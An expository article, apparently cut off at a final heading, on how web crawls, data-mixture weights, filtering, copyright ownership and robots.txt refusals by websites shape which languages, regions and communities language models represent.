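# Whose data counts: how the sources and ownership of training text shape which communities language models represent

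## How a language model comes to reflect its training text

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. It learns to do this from examples, mostly web pages that people wrote for other readers, along with scientific papers, encyclopaedias, forum threads and computer code. Developers collect this writing, discard most of it and train the model on the rest. Many of the writers never learn that their work was used, and some groups wrote far more of the remaining text than others. The question of whose data counts is how much these differences affect what information models can provide, which languages they handle well, how they describe people and whose views they repeat. People also disagree about who should have the power to decide whether a text goes into a model.

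### From web page to model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model works through a huge collection of text, the pretraining corpus, predicting each next token (a word or a fragment of one). After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The result is a base model, which will continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on ratings that record which of two answers people, or other models, preferred.

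The developers of the best-known commercial systems keep most of the details secret. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer access to a model without its training history, while the makers of Qwen and DeepSeek release the finished parameters but only partial information about the training data. Only a handful of open projects give full accounts, including Olmo, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

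*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each step. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and every page that a language classifier did not label as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Software then sorted the remaining pages into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team decided how much to take from each bin. The training run drew on 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the original number. Other developers use similar steps. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes rule-based cleaning, removal of duplicates and model-based filtering of Common Crawl for a model that trained on 20.7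 trillion tokens.

### The mixture formula

A short formula captures what all this sorting does to the model. Divide the corpus into sources and let Dᵢ stand for the distribution of source i, meaning how probable each possible text is if one draws at random from that source. Let wᵢ be the source's weight, the share of training examples that come from it. The weights add up to 1. The model then trains on the mixture

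q = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + wₙDₙ, or q = Σ wᵢDᵢ

which is the form that Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, use in their survey of the field.

Training moves the model toward q by penalizing its predictions. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next and incurs a penalty of −log p, which is small when p is high. Averaged over the corpus, the penalty equals H(q) + KL(q‖p). The first term, the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the writing is, and no model can reduce it. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the mixture, and it reaches zero only when the two match. Suppose that after the words "radio was invented by", seven in ten continuations in the weighted corpus name Guglielmo Marconi and three in ten name Alexander Popov. The model with the lowest average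 penalty gives Marconi a probability of 0.7 and Popov 0.3, regardless of who deserves the credit or how many Italians and Russians there are in the world.

Whoever decides how much weight each source gets in training therefore shapes the model. The simplest choice is to weight each source by its size, which Chen and colleagues describe as a common default in large-scale training. Developers of multilingual models often make the shares more equal instead, by raising each source's share to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the shares add up to 1. If one source has 2% of the text and another has 98%, setting T = 3.33, the value used for the multilingual models XLM-R and mT5, would raise the smaller source to about 24% of training, even though its community has written no additional text.

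Ettinger and colleagues used test scores to choose their mixture of training text. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions, including ones on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They then estimated which mixture would do best on average, with a cap on how often any text could repeat. The table compares the text they had available with the text they used.

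| Source | Share of available text | Share of training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Research papers in LaTeX format | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Code's share more than quadrupled, and within the web pages the procedure strongly favoured science and software. This is a sensible way to build a model that is good at those subjects, but it also amplifies some people's writing more than others', even though authorship was not part of the calculation.

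### What the prompt brings out

A user never meets the whole mixture at once. A question arrives in some language and on some topic, and the model predicts what would follow that particular beginning. In effect it draws on the part of the corpus that resembles the prompt. This is conditioning, and it changes the arithmetic. For a prompt c, the share of the relevant text that comes from source i is

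wᵢDᵢ(c) / Σⱼ wⱼDⱼ(c)

where Dᵢ(c) is how common such text is within that source.

A source that makes up little of a corpus can still supply most of its text on a narrow topic. Suppose source A supplies 98% of a corpus and source B supplies 2%, and a topic fills 10% of B but only 0.01% of A. Text on the topic from B then makes up 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 of the corpus, and text on the topic from A makes up 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.000098. B's share of the text on the topic is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.000098), or about 95%. This share depends heavily on how little of A covers the topic. If the topic filled 1% of A, B's share would fall to about 17%.

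Some theory suggests that real models behave this way. Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved for a simplified kind of data that a model trained on a mixture can infer from a prompt what sort of document it is in, and continue accordingly. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) give a more direct demonstration in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. An ordinary pretrained model produced less toxic text when they put the web address of English Wikipedia in front of its output. But adding invented addresses suited to each test barely changed the same kind of model's scores on question answering (55.8 against 55.7), so the cue seems to have affected tone more than knowledge.

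The clearest case involving language is *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put questions about 21 disputed inventions to eleven current models in twelve languages. Popov appeared in 85% of answers about radio when the question was in Russian, and in about half otherwise. Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, appeared 19 percentage points more often when the question was in Chinese. Bell, Newton and the Wrights appeared in nearly every answer in every language. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since text about Bell is plentiful in every language and text crediting Popov probably is not. However, the study tested finished assistants, and Guey and colleagues say only that the cause may be simple co-occurrence in training text. The same doubt applies to *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit in which questions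 in Chinese reliably brought up China's institutions. Its design could not separate the effects of pretraining text from those of later training or adjustments by the vendor.

In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), however, translating the prompts had only a small effect. Models scored countries' political histories against a rubric, and translation moved the scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points, less than the models differed from one another. The models often reasoned in English whatever the language of the prompt. The prompt's language is therefore better thought of as one cue among several than as a switch between separate national bodies of text.

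When an assistant looks things up, its answers also depend on the documents it finds. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave models two documents in different languages along with each question. The models tended to follow the document in the question's language if the two contradicted each other, but if one lacked the fact, they generally used the other. The facts were too recent for the models to have learned in training. A difference between an assistant's Russian and English answers may therefore come more from what it has just read than from its training text.

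### Where the formula breaks down

Real training only approximates the target mixture q, partly because a model has finite capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but about 80% of them at 40%. Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, a smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still failed to learn them.

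Their explanation is that the model fills its limited capacity like a knapsack, with whatever reduces the average penalty most, and so leaves out facts that rarely appear. The frequency a fact needs to be learned falls as models grow, so large models can learn from much thinner sources than these. Random birthplaces and employers are also a hard test, because no fact helps to predict another; a style or a much-repeated opinion probably takes less room. Still, source B in the invented case could supply 95% of the text on a topic, and a small model could learn little from it.

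Repetition also distorts the weights, because a page that appears ten times in a corpus counts ten times, even if nobody intended it. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, found that duplicates made up more than 60% of the documents in The Pile and about half of those in RedPajama, two widely used open corpora. If source i holds Nᵢ tokens and each appears rᵢ times on average, its real weight is rᵢNᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼNⱼ. Developers now set r deliberately. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, then used a quality classifier to drop the lowest-graded pages and repeat the highest-graded ones up to seven times. Extra copies have less and less effect after the first few, so even the corrected weight overstates the influence of text that a developer repeats many times.

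After pretraining, models go through post-training, which uses data from far fewer people. Peking University's safety preference dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, relies on the judgements of 28 annotators, according to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. How much post-training overrides the corpus is disputed, though Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that most base models were close to neutral between countries and that most of their post-trained versions shifted in the direction associated with the maker's country.

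### Four things "representation" can mean

Arguments about whether a model represents a community often go wrong because people mean different things by "represent". The word has long been ambiguous. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace meanings that range from a proportionate miniature of a population to mere coverage or inclusiveness. For language models, four senses need to be distinguished.

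A community may be represented in the data in the sense that its members wrote some of the text. The weights in the formula directly determine only this kind of representation, and it is unclear what share of the text each community should have. Statisticians can correct a lopsided survey if they know each person's chance of being in it, as Chasalow and Levy explain, but a web crawl comes with no such probabilities. A small, active minority of users also writes most web text, so a group's text may represent only some of its members.

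A model may serve a community well in the community's own language or dialect, giving answers as accurate and useful as anyone else gets. Ziems and colleagues call failures to do so quality-of-service harms. But serving a community well doesn't have to mean writing in its dialect. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language (the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use), cites research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. These users may well still want a model to understand the dialect.

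Another concern is accurate portrayal, which more text does not guarantee and can make worse. According to *Data Caricatures*, adding African American Language to corpora may improve models' understanding of it but also spread misrepresentations, particularly if developers collect the text without the speakers' involvement. A portrayal can also be inaccurate even if it gets the facts right and avoids insults. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compares disabled people's descriptions of themselves with the portrayals that models generate, and warns that models can overcorrect by making disabled people unrealistically virtuous. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made a group exotic, or erased a subculture, without stating anything false. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) objects that AI researchers and anonymous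 raters now judge such cases, often with little experience of the lives portrayed.

Finally, a model may reflect a community's opinions, answering contested questions much as its members would. A model could write faultless Korean and describe Korea fairly but still answer questions about family or religion as a Californian might. Because members of a community disagree with one another, no single answer can match all their opinions.

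### Author, owner, controller

Whose text it is can be similarly unclear. The author wrote it. The legal owner holds the copyright, and may be a publisher or an employer. Whoever can admit or block a crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) has practical control. All three may be the same person for a personal blog. With a scientific article, often a researcher writes it, a publisher owns it, and a university library hosts the copy that the crawler finds.

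To collect academic PDFs for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran a crawler that obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website's operator states what crawlers may copy. The operator therefore decided whether the crawler could copy a paper, and an author who objected would have had to persuade the operator to block it.

Ownership mattered at a later stage, when the team wanted to use SwallowMath, a dataset of mathematical web pages reworded by Meta's Llama models. Llama's licence put restrictions on the result, so the team had Alibaba's Qwen3 reword the same collection of pages with the same instructions. This produced 5.6 billion tokens free of Meta's restrictions, though the people who wrote the mathematics had no say in either version.

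This kind of rewriting also makes it harder to tell who wrote a text. For another dataset, the team had a model turn Reddit posts and replies into quiz questions, and used 5.9 billion tokens of them in a later stage of training. Tracing such a question to the person whose comment supplied the answer requires a record of provenance, meaning where a text came from, who made it and what happened to it before training.

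## Who writes and owns the text that models are trained on

Almost no web page comes with a record of who wrote it, so researchers rely on clues such as the page's address, its language and spelling, or surveys of the people who use the site. These clues are weakest for Common Crawl, the largest source of training text.

### Common Crawl's small sites

Common Crawl, an American organization founded in 2007, gives away copies of web pages but owns none of the writing in them. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a release of 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that much of social media is missing because the crawler doesn't log in to websites. Several of the most frequent domains in December 2025 hosted other people's writing, including Wikipedia, the fan encyclopaedias at Fandom,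 and Blogspot, which Google owns but bloggers write.

Famous sites make up less of the archive than one might expect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) samples 5.1 million pages from releases between 2019 and 2026 and ranks domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number of sites linking to a domain and with how widely linked those sites are. The table gives the paper's figures for August 2026, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of text.

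| Sites | Share of domains | Share of pages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most linked | 0.001% | 2.7% | WordPress.org, Harvard, the Financial Times |
| Next three tiers | 1% | 26.7% | Universities, national news outlets, the Utah Bar Association |
| Two least linked tiers | 99% | 70.5% | A Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon, a Florida Elks Lodge |

The typical page comes from a small business, a local organization or someone's personal site, and it may not end up in a model's training data. Selection that favours science and software, as the Olmo 3 team's did, probably excludes a larger share of pages from small sites, such as a rabbit breeder's, than from Harvard's.

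Language models now write or edit a growing share of this text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They combined two detectors and used pages crawled before 2022 to estimate each one's false positive rate. The 24% includes pages that a person drafted and a model polished. The share was 27.5% on the least linked sites and 11.6% on the most linked ones. People outside large institutions publish mainly on small sites, where text written or edited by models has spread furthest. If a hairdresser in Lagos has a chatbot write her website, the crawl gains a page from Nigeria, but the English on it is the chatbot's rather than hers.

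### Where the pages come from

The simplest way to estimate where a web page comes from is to look at its country domain, such as .de or .ng. By Common Crawl's count, European country domains supplied 29.7% of the pages in releases from the first months of 2026, nearly fifty times the 0.6% from African ones. Asian domains supplied 8.9% and South American ones 3.0%. This method undercounts regions where many sites use generic domains. North America's share is just 1.6% because most American sites use .com. The .com and .net domains hold 45% of pages, which the count can't assign to any continent. African businesses use .com too, so Africa's true share is probably higher than 0.6%, but nobody knows by how much.

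In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) examined all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), two open corpora that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Their software looked for regional hints anywhere in a page's address and checked them against a table of 1.3 million address patterns. It could assign a region to 25.6% of documents, leaving about three quarters without a label. In the cases they checked, even the labels they trusted most matched the country of the web server only 22% of the time and the region declared on the page 41% of the time. A mismatch doesn't prove the label wrong, because these are different things; an Egyptian recipe site may well run on a French server. Al Ghussin and colleagues treat the labels as weak evidence and make no claim about where authors live.

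### English, and which English

Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) report in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 release were mainly in English. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) compare slightly earlier page counts with numbers of speakers. English accounted for 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers, Chinese for 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic for 0.7% and 4.1%. Relative to its number of speakers, English was therefore about thirteen times as well represented as Arabic.

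Speaker numbers don't explain the rest of the ranking well either. In July 2026 Persian had slightly more pages than Arabic (0.70% against 0.65%), although far fewer people speak it. These figures count pages regardless of length, so the shares of words may differ.

Developers' choices add to the web's skew toward English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collected figures that developers had published for older models. English made up about 93% of the training text for GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2. These shares are more than double its share of the crawl, so the web's skew accounts for only part of the dominance of English in these models.

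Nayeem and Rafiei also compared American and British English in six pretraining corpora. They compiled 1,813 pairs of variants, covering both spelling (-ize and -ise, for example) and vocabulary, and counted how often each form appeared. American spellings had the larger share in all six corpora, from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels. The American share for vocabulary ranged from 61% to 75%. These shares look much too high when the comparison includes writers in India, Nigeria and Australia, where schools, courts and newspapers also follow largely British conventions. They may not look excessive when the comparison is with Britain alone, since Americans outnumber Britons about five to one. The method doesn't distinguish Indian writers from British ones, and it misses whatever is distinctive about Indian English.

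Common Crawl's language statistics cover only the 160 languages that its detection software recognizes, according to Vaughan, an engineer there. *FineWeb2* (2025) sorted pages into 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of these, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites such as ebible.org, jw.org, pngscriptures.org and jesusforafrica.net. Translators wrote the text on the Bible sites, which religious organizations often run. A corpus may therefore include a language but contain little that its speakers wrote to one another or about their own lives.

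Common Crawl is trying to widen its coverage. Vaughan reports that 67 volunteers have contributed to a list of more than 4,700 non-English addresses from which the crawler can start. The list is tiny compared with two billion pages, but each address may lead the crawler to many others. In his *Q2 2026 Update*, Rich Skrenta of the Common Crawl Foundation wrote that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". Even a perfect sample of the open web would still have most of the gaps described here, because they arise from who publishes on it.

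### Wikipedia, Reddit's links, news and books

Early language models relied on a few smaller sources, and more is known about who writes them. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research on these writers in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*

Volunteers write Wikipedia. They keep their copyright but license the text for anyone to reuse, and the Wikimedia Foundation, an American charity, hosts it. Most editors are men, few live in rural areas, and a small minority produces most of the content. The English edition covers the whole world, but from a largely Anglo-American angle. The ten people it mentioned most often were seven US presidents, two figures from Christianity and Queen Victoria. Wikipedia is now a very small share of a large English corpus, as the Olmo 3 mixture showed. Its editors have more influence indirectly, because developers have used Wikipedia as a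 model of good writing when filtering other text.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on WebText, a corpus it built from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. OpenAI never released WebText, but outside researchers made a replica, OpenWebText, which Gururangan and colleagues analysed. They found that 1% of the replica's 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian were the largest sources, with 1.5% each, and most of the other leading sites were British or American news outlets.

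Reddit users selected these pages, journalists wrote many of them, and publishers generally owned the articles. Each group has its own skew. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men and 59% were under 30. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. These figures are old and cover the United States or a single website. They also describe the people associated with a source, and nobody measured who wrote the documents themselves. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that the corpora don't record who wrote each document. Their conclusion that the standard sources favour wealthier, white and male English speakers is plausible, but they inferred it from who works and volunteers where.

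Developers now start from whole crawls, and pages are less concentrated in a few domains. In the August 2026 figures above, the most linked 1% of domains held about 29% of pages. The comparison with OpenWebText's 75% is rough, because Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by links and Gururangan and colleagues by number of documents, but the difference in ranking alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. News also makes up a smaller share. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media, a category that includes both independent and government-controlled outlets, supplied between 0.2% and 0.5% of English FineWeb pages in crawls from 2013 to 2020. In OpenWebText, the BBC's share alone was three times the higher figure.

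News text is also extremely skewed between languages. *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive, gains millions of articles a month in each of its five largest languages (English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian). In the small languages it plots for comparison, the monthly count is ten thousand to a million times lower. A single publisher may account for all the articles in one of these languages one month, and there may be none the next.

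Books have the clearest authorship of any training text, and their use is often the most contested. BookCorpus held 7,185 self-published novels. The much larger Books3, part of The Pile, apparently came from a pirated collection of hundreds of thousands of copyrighted e-books. Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common authors in Books3 were American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books. Publishers had chosen these authors long before developers used their books, and a 2020 survey found that only 5% of staff in American publishing were Black.

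### Are corpora archives?

*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) argues that pretraining corpora are informal archives. Like archives, they bring writing by many people into a named collection that others use to produce knowledge. Archivists' central decision is whether a document is worth keeping, which they call appraisal. They have argued for decades about the resulting gaps, or "silences", partly because historians who wanted to write about marginalized people found little about them in the archives. Corpus makers also appraise text when they decide what counts as good, offensive or private. They mostly use software to do this, and most publish little about their reasons.

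The archive view draws attention to what happens to a corpus after its first use. Academics assembled BookCorpus for a model unrelated to chatbots. Google then used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and other developers followed Google's example. The creators of BookCorpus no longer distribute it, but copies are easy to find. The Pile went offline after a copyright notice about Books3, but developers kept using it. A few people's choices about whose writing to keep can therefore affect later models, including those built by developers who never considered those choices.

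The analogy with archives is weaker when it comes to inclusion. A historian can build a chapter on one letter from an archive, but one document among billions counts for very little in training. Missing documents are a problem in both cases, but a community whose writing is in the corpus may still have no noticeable effect on the model, like the invented biographies that small models failed to learn.

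Appraisal also does not explain every silence, because corpus makers cannot reject news stories that nobody published in a small language. Archivists address this with community archives, in which the people concerned help decide what to collect. Of the four corpora that Desai and colleagues compare, ROOTS comes closest to this approach. More than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries built it, and it covers 59 languages, while the other three corpora are in English. Desai and colleagues concede that community-built corpora may look impractical at the largest scales, and warn that such projects can add to the burdens on marginalized people. As one compromise, they suggest that communities help set the criteria for quality or offensiveness, which developers would then apply with software.

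Their most practical demand is better records. Archivists document where a collection came from and give readers a guide to its contents. ROOTS has a public search tool, and Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo model, came with code for rebuilding it. Commercial developers offer nothing comparable for their training data.

### What companies disclose

Developers used to disclose more about their training data. OpenAI listed the most common domains in WebText and published language statistics for GPT-3. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, however, it withheld how it had built the dataset, and leading developers now rarely disclose more than general categories such as public web data and licensed data. Researchers therefore study open corpora instead. These are a reasonable guide to the text models take from the public web, but a much less reliable guide to a whole training mixture, which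 may also include licensed newspapers, scanned books, users' conversations and the output of other models.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name the main public datasets they used and say whether they trained on licensed, user or synthetic data. If they scraped the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. They can give the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

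Such lists should help a newspaper learn whether a company scraped its site. They are much less useful for identifying which communities wrote the text. Blogspot is a single entry, whether its bloggers write in Portuguese or Tamil. If a company's crawler reached as many domains as Common Crawl's did in August 2026, the company would list about 3.3 million of them and omit nearly 30 million, most of them small sites.

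## How website owners' refusals change the training data

A newspaper that finds its domain in a company's training summary has no practical way to remove its articles from the finished model, but it can refuse further crawling by the company. Many website owners have done so since 2023. Some kinds of site refuse much more often than others, which changes the mix of text left for later models.

### How a refusal removes a page

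Website owners usually refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a site. The convention dates from 1994. To ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site, an owner writes "User-agent: GPTBot" followed by "Disallow: /". An asterisk in place of the name addresses every crawler. A crawler that follows the convention downloads this file first, looks for rules that apply to it and skips the pages they exclude.

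Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, matters most for open corpora. If a newspaper blocks CCBot in March, its pages will be missing from later releases and from any corpus built on those releases, but the copies in older releases will remain. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that pages from sites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025 made up 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found a share of more than 20% for text collected before 2024. That study sampled only the million most visited sites, where refusals are more common, and used rules from August 2025, so the two figures needn't conflict.

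Blocking one site also leaves copies of its text on others. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for long passages from the New York Times. They found one in 0.354% of documents before the deletion and still found one in 0.267% afterwards, in many cases because another site had republished the article.

The file gives owners only limited control. They can't use it to set a price or to check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot (*terms.txt*, 2026). They can refuse training but accept search only if the crawler's operator provides separate names for the two. Google lets owners bar "Google-Extended", a name that exists only for this purpose, and stay in its search results. Owners also have to know which names to list, and most sites probably have no one keeping track (*Putting GenAI on Notice*, 2025).

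European Union law lets rights holders refuse text and data mining in machine-readable form, and several newer signals express that refusal more directly. The TDM Reservation Protocol puts it in a separate file or in a page's code. Content Signals, which the internet services company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line such as "ai-train=no" to robots.txt. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from a standards body for news media, now lists thirteen recommended techniques for publishers. Most owners still rely on robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found "noai" tags, another alternative, on fewer than 0.2% of the sites they analysed.

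### Which crawlers comply

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested it by running four versions of the file on a busy university website for two weeks each. Under the strictest version, which barred most crawlers from the whole site, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested only robots.txt itself. About 97% of the requests from Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, were for pages it was barred from.

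*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports similar results from two test websites over six months. Seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited obeyed robots.txt, including CCBot and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider read the file but downloaded the pages anyway. Apple's crawler obeyed in one of the two studies and mostly didn't in the other. Kim and colleagues note that impostors sometimes use another crawler's name, which can make a compliant crawler appear to disobey.

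Refusals in robots.txt work fairly well against Common Crawl and the largest American companies' training crawlers, but much less well against some tools that fetch pages at a user's request. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that 20 of 23 third-party crawlers that supplied web pages to ChatGPT apps never checked robots.txt.

### Which news outlets refuse

Few owners refused AI crawlers before August 2023, when OpenAI announced GPTBot. A 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues tracked restrictions on AI crawlers in three open corpora. According to *terms.txt*, these restrictions were almost nonexistent in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than 5% of the corpora's tokens, including over a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains. These figures count only restrictions in robots.txt. When the audit also counted terms of service, which most crawlers can't read, 45%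 of C4, one of the three corpora, was restricted.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied which websites were refusing crawlers by the autumn of 2025. They downloaded the available robots.txt files from the million sites that Chrome users visit most and traced older versions through Common Crawl's archives. Of the million sites, 10.6% disallowed GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. The researchers then matched 3,668 news outlets to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy and political leaning.

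| Rating of the outlet | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The accuracy and political ratings probably overlap, so the table may show one difference twice. The gap between left and right also depends on how one measures political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified about 15,200 sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans in the United States had shared links to them on Twitter. Sites with strongly Democratic and strongly Republican audiences blocked GPTBot at nearly the same rate (7.3% and 7.0%), while sites with balanced audiences blocked it more often (18.5%). This difference between balanced and partisan sites is new. In September 2022, the two groups blocked CCBot at similarly low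 rates (2.6% and 3.0%).

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites, up from 23% in September 2023, and 9.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. Popularity explains some of this gap, since the two groups behaved similarly among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but diverged among less visited ones. The study uses the same organization's ratings as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, so it isn't an independent check on their findings. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) finds a similar gap among 9,611 publishers, with 47% of high-factual outlets and 8% of low-factual ones restricting an AI crawler.

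Some sites have their servers turn crawlers away instead of using robots.txt to ask them to stay out. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues visited sites under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused to deliver the page. Under another Anthropic name, reputable sites refused more often, at 18.0% against 10.2%. Studies of robots.txt alone may therefore overstate how open misinformation sites are, at least to some crawlers. However, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that some popular right-wing misinformation sites had added a rule explicitly admitting GPTBot.

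### What these rates would do to a corpus

A simple calculation shows how much difference such rates could make. Let s be the share of news text that comes from high-rated outlets before anyone refuses, and let a and b be the proportions of high-rated and low-rated outlets that block the crawler. The high-rated share afterwards is

s′ = s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

Suppose the two groups start with equal amounts of text, so s = 0.5. With the GPTBot rates from the table, 44.6% of the high-rated text and 96.3% of the low-rated text remain. The high-rated share falls from 50% to 0.446 / (0.446 + 0.963), or about 32%.

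This estimate assumes that the outlets blocking crawlers have as much text as the others, that crawlers obey the refusals, and that the developer cannot get the text another way. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If the larger outlets are the ones that block, as seems likely, the high-rated share would fall further. It would fall less if the developer used republished articles, paid licences or older crawls. If half the text in the corpus predates the refusals, for example, the share falls only to about 42%. The developer could also give the remaining high-rated text more weight. For a corpus built on Common Crawl, the relevant rates are CCBot's rather than GPTBot's. The CCBot rates that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues recorded in May 2025, 48.3% for reputable sites and 3.1% for misinformation sites, give a high-rated share of about 35%.

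### What has changed in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for such a shift in real training data by comparing FineWeb's text from a 2020 crawl with its text from 2025. The share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. This is a large relative fall, but if the percentages are of the whole release, as they appear to be, the change affects only 0.2% of the text.

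Their figures for partisan text are harder to interpret. In one passage, the strongly right-leaning share rises from 19.3% to 24.8% and the strongly left-leaning share from 18.9% to 22.4%, which together would be 47% of the text in 2025. Elsewhere, the share from all strongly partisan sites rises from 27.7% to only 31.0%, and the discussion gives a third set of increases for a different division of years. These numbers can't all have the same denominator. None is plausible as a share of all FineWeb text either, because partisan sites don't produce a third of the English web. They are probably shares of the text from sites with a political rating. All three sets show increases, but the size of the change is uncertain. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports a comparable trend, with government-controlled outlets supplying a growing share of the pages.

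Refusals may not be the cause, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that they are. Between 2020 and 2025, Common Crawl also changed which pages it visited, and sites opened and closed.

However, they also scored samples from every FineWeb release since 2015 with the classifier that Hugging Face had used to select FineWeb-Edu. The share of text that passed its threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, whereas one might expect quality to fall if good sites were leaving. This is decent evidence against a general decline in textbook-like writing. It is weak evidence about accuracy or political balance, because a classifier of this kind may well give a high score to a fluent but false health article.

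Fan and colleagues tested the effect on models directly by training one small model on the full FineWeb-Edu and another on a version without the refusing sites. The models averaged 42.5 and 42.8, respectively, on ten general tests. They then removed 1,158 news publishers altogether, and the score was 42.6. The models trained without the refused text did worse on facts from tables and lists and on statements written to deceive. In other experiments, adding refused medical sites back late in training improved medical knowledge. General knowledge evidently survives because so many other sites repeat it. None of these tests measured whose views or experiences the models had picked up, so a community could lose much of its presence without the scores changing.

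### Who sets the signal

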